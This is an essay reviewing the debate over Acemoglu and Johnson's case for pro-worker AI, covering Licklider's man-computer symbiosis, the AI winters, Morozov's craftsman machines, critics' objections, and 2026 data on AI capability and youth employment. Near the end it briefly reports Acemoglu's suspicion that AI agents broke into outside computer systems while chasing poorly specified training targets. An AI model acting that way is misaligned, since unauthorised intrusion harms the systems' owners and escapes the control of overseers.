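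The success of this programme is awkward for Acemoglu and Johnson because the office software they blame for the turn towards automation around 1980 often ran on interactive machines of the kind Licklider and Engelbart had wanted. A word processor augments a manager who now types her own letters, but it takes work from the typist who used to type them. If the same machine can do both, we can infer little about its effect on employment from its origin in the augmentation tradition.

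### Competition and the "AI winter"

Grudin, who worked on human-computer interaction within several AI groups, gives Acemoglu and Johnson better support than the other historians do. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how designers can make that easier. Grudin argues that the field competed with AI for money, students and attention, and did well when AI did badly.

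| Period | AI | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1960 | Brief lull after early disappointments | Sutherland gets time on the TX-2 and builds Sketchpad |
| Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | Large, growing support from IPTO | Slow progress |
| Mid-1970s to early 1980s | "Winter" after unmet promises | New laboratories at Xerox, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere |
| 1980s | Boom in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project | Commercial success of graphical interfaces, but a smaller share of funding |
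| 1990s | Second "winter" | Computer science departments add courses and hire staff |

The competition was partly intellectual. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Researchers who believed this saw little point in improving screen layouts or command names, because they expected intelligent machines to solve any remaining design problems soon. During the 1980s AI boom, according to Grudin, the research consortium MCC rejected some proposals on human-computer interaction because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold. He also recalls a National Science Foundation manager whose proudest achievement was doubling the already large funding for natural language understanding, at a time when AI topics were taking much of the foundation's budget for human interaction.

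AI took resources from the study of human-computer interaction, but not permanently, and the dates do not fit the economic story well. The turn towards automation around 1980 came during what Grudin describes as an AI winter and a springtime for human-computer interaction. The AI boom that followed may have reinforced that turn, but can hardly have started it. Not all the AI money went to machines that replace people, either. The Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $400 million (in 2009 dollars) in 1988, promised an autonomous land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battlefield management system. The last two resemble the help that Licklider had imagined for a commander.

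Grudin also notes that the branch of human-computer interaction he describes concentrated on people who chose to use computers, such as programmers and later the owners of personal computers. Specialists in other fields studied data-entry clerks and others whose jobs required them to use a machine. Like Licklider, the researchers closest to symbiosis therefore paid the least attention to routine workers.

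Haigh disputes that there was a first AI winter, and so rejects Acemoglu and Johnson's statement that funding dried up after the early predictions failed. Many accounts blame a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh replies that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, at Edinburgh, and that its effect abroad is unclear. He also points to the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when one ACM member in eleven belonged to it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

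These figures measure interest, which can grow while grants shrink. Grudin reports that British funding almost disappeared and that ARPA ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975. Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. Congress had barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, and grants now came with more conditions. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him, summarises his view as a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the field grew elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson's statement is accurate for Britain and some elite American groups, but misleading for AI as a whole. Grudin and Haigh both accept that there was a real winter from the late 1980s.

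Lighthill's recommendations are also relevant to the book's argument, because a government that followed them would have stopped pursuing human parity and continued to automate factories. He supported practical work on industrial automation and research on the brain, and opposed only the attempt to combine them in a science of machine intelligence.

### Symbiosis and air defence

Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996) places symbiosis in the context of the Cold War. In Haigh's summary, Edwards argues that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing, and that ARPA drew AI into a hopeless effort to enclose the United States in high-technology defences.

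Much in Licklider's career supports Edwards. In 1950 he joined an acoustics laboratory at MIT that the Navy funded almost entirely. He then took part in Project Charles, a study of air defence, where he pressed for attention to human factors, according to *Extending Interactivity* (2019). The study eventually led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in which operators and commanders worked with computers that coordinated the defences against bombers. In 1957 Licklider drafted a paper titled "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man–Machine System for Thinking". Kita reads it as evidence that his network of thinking centres began as a transformation of SAGE. His experience of SAGE may also explain his 1960 complaint about semi-automatic systems.

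IPTO also had a military purpose. The Kennedy administration wanted better command and control, and a 1961 study for ARPA took an automated system as the ultimate goal. The study found that people commonly overrated what computers could do, and concluded that a command's personnel must "still" be its main processors of information. This reason for keeping people in charge, that the machines were inadequate, would no longer hold once the machines improved.

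The military did not control everything that researchers did with its money. The 1961 study never mentioned time-sharing, which was poorly suited to command and control because it could not support good displays. Licklider made it his priority anyway and assured his researchers that the military would need the results. Haigh calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions, and the description could also fit Licklider. Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research funding in the 1950s, so almost any expensive computing research would have had military funding. Edwards's account is therefore more persuasive about where Licklider's problems came from than about what he did with them. Even so, it makes him an unlikely founder for a programme about ordinary workers' wages.

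### Brodey and Johnson's laboratory

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, finds a lost alternative outside Licklider's circle. Avery Johnson and Warren Brodey, early members of the American Society for Cybernetics, ran a privately funded laboratory on Boston's waterfront. The laboratory, which Morozov dates to 1967, lasted about eighteen months. Its projects included a dancing suit and responsive chairs and mattresses.

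In the *Financial Times* essay *The AI We Could Have Had*, Morozov (2024) explains that Johnson and Brodey wanted computers to be more like craftsmen than slaves. A slave obeys, while a good craftsman may question an order and teach the customer something. Wiener had worried that the owners of mechanical slaves might lose control of them, but Johnson and Brodey worried that obedient machines would narrow the people who used them. They thought the thermostat, a standard example of feedback, was a bad model for taste in music or even for a comfortable chair, because it keeps a room at a temperature somebody has already chosen. When Morozov asked whether the chairs would find each user's ideal position, Brodey replied, "There is no ideal anything, because we are constantly changing."

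In *Boston Review* (2024), Morozov extends the criticism to augmentation. His example is the Coordinator, office software that the computer scientist Terry Winograd designed with Fernando Flores in the 1980s, after giving up on replicating human intelligence. Employees labelled each message as a request, a promise or an order, so that colleagues knew how to respond. Critics complained that this strengthened managers' control. Morozov's deeper objection is that the Coordinator still served goals somebody had defined in advance.

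Morozov's argument also bears on Licklider and on Acemoglu and Johnson, though he does not apply it to them. Acemoglu and Johnson's standard of machine usefulness leaves open where people's objectives come from. The argument has less force against Licklider, because he wanted computers to help people formulate their problems. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders objected that solving problems and pursuing goals is not a bad thing. Replying in the same *Boston Review* forum, Morozov accepted that people always have projects and ends, but said that people reinterpret these as they go. He wants "an alternative non-AI project" that would use some of the same technology to cultivate moral reasoning, political imagination and taste.

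The laboratory's failure had causes besides its ideas. According to Morozov's *Boston Review* essay, its members refused to work with the corporate and military institutions that paid for computing, and took no practical steps towards a political alternative. Nicholas Negroponte, a young architecture professor who knew the founders, by contrast took up their interest in playfulness and later founded the MIT Media Lab with corporate and Pentagon money. Morozov complains that the playfulness became a way to sell gadgets. The laboratory lasted eighteen months, so its work cannot show that craftsman-like machines would have worked for millions of people. Morozov defends his historical hypotheticals as a way to "crack open our imagination", not as a roadmap.

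## Whether the direction of AI can be chosen

Morozov can use a lost laboratory just to help people imagine alternatives, but Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to redirect AI, so they need to show that a society can choose its technologies. Several reviewers think they failed to show this.

### Precedents for steering invention

The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, objects to the idea that entrepreneurs choose between automation and new tasks from a "menu of technologies". He found no case in *Power and Progress* of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology to benefit workers. American unions in the 1960s insisted on training their members to operate new machinery that employers had already chosen. Smith also sees no reason to think the people who commercialised the telegraph had different motives from those who commercialised the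 power loom.

Acemoglu and Johnson have indirect evidence that the direction of AI can be chosen. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, reports their finding that companies chose differently in countries where labour had more power, and still competed globally. He considers this a compelling answer to employers who say that competition forces them to automate. Japan is a less encouraging example. The book praises its car makers for combining automation with new tasks, but Smith points out that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s. Even if companies can choose their technology, choosing better may not be enough to raise wages.

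Acemoglu and Johnson's more direct precedent is renewable energy, where government policy turned innovation away from fossil fuels. This is good evidence that governments can change what engineers work on. But officials can measure a power station's emissions, and they know that the market goes wrong because polluters do not pay for the damage. In a passage that Smith quotes, Acemoglu and Johnson admit that it is "much harder" to determine how digital technologies affect wages, inequality and surveillance.

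In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) offer precedents closer to AI. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10 per cent of American hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. A programme created in 1996 subsidises internet connections for schools and libraries. Government insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health care, and public money pays for 92 per cent of school spending, so the state has a lot of influence over what hospitals and schools buy. But both policies spread technology that already existed, and neither selected a design for its effect on nurses or teachers.

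The same paper gives a small example of an invention made for workers. Food-delivery workers in China are expected to phone customers to get into buildings, which puts hearing-impaired workers at a disadvantage. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform built a chatbot that turns the worker's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews between hearing-impaired workers and their colleagues. The hearing-impaired workers then outperformed the others, as their greater experience would suggest. The platform also gained, so the case offers little evidence about what happens when a business would profit more from replacing its workers.

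Thomas gives an example of workers who did have to fight. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won an agreement that studios may not require them to use AI, and that a writer who reworks an AI draft receives the same credit and pay as for an original one. The agreement changed how studios use AI, but not what AI companies invent. Acemoglu and his co-authors now also put more weight on how AI is used, writing that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision for using existing and emerging ones. This makes the writers' agreement a better precedent and a wrong turn in the 1950s less important, because employers and workers can contest the use of each new tool.

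### Predicting what an invention will do

Smith's second objection is that nobody can predict whether an invention will replace workers or augment them. Some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. Economists disagree even about the effects of machines that factories already use. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the United States, while Smith lists six later studies of robots and other advanced technology that mostly found job gains. Several of these compare individual companies, so they may miss jobs lost at competitors, and Smith accepts that the overall effect is unknown. He concludes that officials judging machines that do not yet exist would be "throwing darts at a dartboard". AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) raises the same objection.

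In the book, Acemoglu and Johnson answer by looking at labour's share of value added, which is the fraction of a company's output, minus what it pays suppliers, that goes to workers. Automation tends to reduce this share, so they propose subsidies for technologies that increase it. A government could pay a subsidy for using a technology after observing its effect on the share, which would meet part of Smith's objection, but a subsidy for developing a technology would still require a forecast.

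Labour's share is also an imperfect measure of workers' welfare. Suppose a company adds $100 million of value a year and pays $60 million of it to its workers. A new system raises the value to $120 million and the same workers' pay to $66 million. Labour's share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, so the system would not qualify for the subsidy, although the workers earn 10 per cent more.

The 2026 paper uses a different standard, under which a technology is pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology and call only the kind that creates new tasks unambiguously pro-worker. A tool that makes electricians faster may also lower the price of their work, and one that lets beginners do an expert's job helps the beginners but exposes the expert to competition.

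This is stricter than machine usefulness, which included better tools for existing work. It also fits awkwardly with the paper's use of Licklider. The authors quote his hope for a partnership that would "think as no human brain has ever thought" and call it their vision too. But much of what he wanted from a computer was faster help with work that scientists already did, which is ambiguous under the new scheme.

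Gans finds a paradox in the definition. Expertise earns a high wage partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people an ability can make that ability less valuable. Education does the same, yet nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge the trade-off, but their definition puts the value of expertise ahead of access to it, and they do not fully explain why.

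Their own examples show how hard classification is. One AI assistant, Empowerment Companion, guides cleaners through their tasks and uses a camera to check the results. Amazon manages some of its delivery drivers through an app, Flex. The authors guess that the two tools are technically similar but differ in intention. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance as well. An official who approved the assistant because it helped cleaners could therefore turn out to be wrong even if the technology did not change.

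The paper's nine policy proposals do not all require such predictions:

| Proposal | How it would work | Does it require predicting effects on workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Public money supports tools for clinicians and teachers | Yes |
| Expertise in government | A federal AI division advises other agencies | No, though it could improve predictions |
| Research grants | Agencies fund AI designed to work well with people | Partly |
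| Competitive prizes | Developers compete instead of building to a fixed specification | Partly, since judges can test the entries |
| Tax reform | Hiring and training face the same marginal tax as equipment and software | No |
| Competition policy | Regulators examine mergers and predatory pricing more strictly | No |
| Worker voice | Unions and others help set rules on AI at work, including surveillance | No |
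| Ownership of expertise | People gain more control over the use of their work to train AI | No |
| Looser licensing | Nurse practitioners, for example, may do more of what doctors do | Partly |

Smith would prefer to raise labour's share afterwards, through stronger bargaining institutions and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. He adds that a wage subsidy would encourage inventions that make workers worth hiring, if entrepreneurs can foresee such effects. Taxing labour and software equally would have much the same effect. The two sides are therefore close on taxes and disagree mainly over grants and purchasing, where officials have to back particular tools.

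Gans calls the nine proposals a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a market failure. This is fair to some of them, such as expertise in government, but too harsh on others. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that employers want to avoid high wages and that start-ups build what the dominant AI companies will buy, and the latter is a reason for competition policy. Opponents of the programme have called it vague, and Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), which defends Acemoglu from the left, also calls his proposals "all too vague".

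### Choice and power

In *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Sarewitz questions whether the direction of technology can be chosen at all. Acemoglu and Johnson repeatedly write that some outcome was not inevitable. Sarewitz calls this a truism that doesn't show that any particular alternative was plausible, or that a society can now choose a particular future. He argues that, on the scale that affects wages, technologies emerge from institutions, interests and beliefs that nobody controls. He reads the book's own history as showing that companies adopted worker-friendly technology when scarce labour and politically strong workers left them no choice.

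If Sarewitz is right, the direction of technology follows from the distribution of power. The Economic Policy Institute takes a similar view of the United States, blaming falling pay shares on deliberate decisions that weakened unions, held down the minimum wage and tolerated unemployment. A government that accepted this account would strengthen workers' bargaining position before trying to design pro-worker AI.

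Acemoglu and Johnson can accept much of this, since they also want stronger unions. Scott Morton (2024), in *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, summarises their thesis as the claim that governance, not competition, determines whether technology benefits society. On this reading, society makes the choice through laws and institutions, so no single inventor or manager has to be free to make it. A tax, for example, can change what thousands of constrained businesses do. Sarewitz's objection is stronger against the claim that society could have had a specific alternative, such as an economy built around Licklider's symbiosis.

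In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu argues that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, then "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". This argument concerns who ought to choose, and does not establish that legislatures can predict the results well enough to choose wisely.

### How well machines imitate people

Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 prediction of so-so automation also rested on the technical premise that much human expertise is hard to transfer to a machine. Gans replied that year that AI coding tools had already raised programmers' productivity by as much as 50 per cent. He added that businesses have to reorganise to use AI, so they adopt it only where the gain is large. Thomas called the book's description of an "AI illusion" premature, and wrote that if generative AI proved as powerful as many believed, it would do far more than so-so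 automation.

The premise looks weaker in 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study in *Science* in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, but it is a skill that takes many years to learn.

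Software development gives more support to the case for partnership. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, though AI wrote most of the production code. This resembles Licklider's division of labour, which he expected to be temporary.

Acemoglu and his co-authors now argue less that machines imitate people poorly and more that machines are unreliable. They say an automatic system has to work almost perfectly, because nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that invented figures. A collaborator can make mistakes and still help, as a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible. This is persuasive for spreadsheets, but an employer compares a machine with the people who would otherwise do the job. If those people are wrong more often than the machine, it does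 not need to be nearly perfect to replace them.

A partnership can also do worse than a machine alone. Suppose a system diagnoses 83 of 100 cases correctly, and a doctor reviews them all. She corrects a quarter of its 17 mistakes, or about four, but wrongly overrules a tenth of its correct answers, or about eight. Together they get 79 right. These review rates are invented to illustrate how adding an expert can lower accuracy when the machine is the better diagnostician. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge research by Vaccaro, Almaatoq and Malone, among others, in which some combinations of people and AI beat both working alone, while others do worse than one of them. They want public grants to improve the design of these combinations.

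Acemoglu and Johnson have revised some of their expectations. In 2023, customer service was one of their main examples of work that AI would do badly. In 2026 they write that AI seems likely to automate many core roles in customer service, coding, translation and medical diagnosis. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, quotes Acemoglu praising AI's mathematical proofs and dismissing the view that it only produces plausible noise.

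They have not given up the premise altogether. In the 2026 paper, they call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities, a distant goal, though they say they cannot rule out its early arrival. In the July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, Acemoglu predicts that within ten years AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 per cent of work. He points to speech recognition, which Licklider had hoped to have within five years. Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997, but consumers gained little for two decades because of corporate takeovers and compatibility problems. The comparison is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but it is not evidence that machines lack the ability to do the work.

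Acemoglu has also begun to call AI's failures "distorted intelligence". He suspects that agents which broke into outside computer systems were following training targets that nobody could fully specify. This is close to Wiener's bottle factory, where a machine causes ruin by following its instructions. Gans replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. He also objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, because it would leave experimentation to a few organisations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear.

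### Jobs and the distribution of gains

Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts forecasts about work into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect more new opportunities than losses. It places Acemoglu among the patient.

Employment data do not yet show which of them is right. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially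 cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so factors other than AI may explain part of the decline elsewhere.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without eliminating the jobs, which would be consistent with steady total employment. AI could still hurt beginners if employers automate the simpler tasks that beginners used to learn on, though none of these figures establishes that this has happened.

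So-so automation becomes less likely as AI becomes more capable, because more capable AI raises productivity more. But workers gain only if the savings create demand for tasks that employers give to people. In the Industrial Revolution, spinning machines made yarn cheap and increased the need for weavers. Factories then mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early nineteenth century. British wages eventually recovered with new work in railways, engineering and offices.

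A sufficiently capable AI could do the new work as well, and most of the gains would then go to its owners. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a tool that let anyone do anything without expertise would reduce or eliminate the scarcity value of labour. Pro-worker design would then offer little protection, and Smith's argument for redistribution would be stronger. Acemoglu has moved some way towards redistribution. Thomas noted that Acemoglu and Johnson strongly preferred redirecting technology over a universal basic income in their 2023 book, while Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, calls for pro-worker AI together with a stronger safety net and more redistribution. Acemoglu still does not think money alone would be enough, and he doubts that liberal democracy could survive if more than half the population were jobless and felt dispensable.
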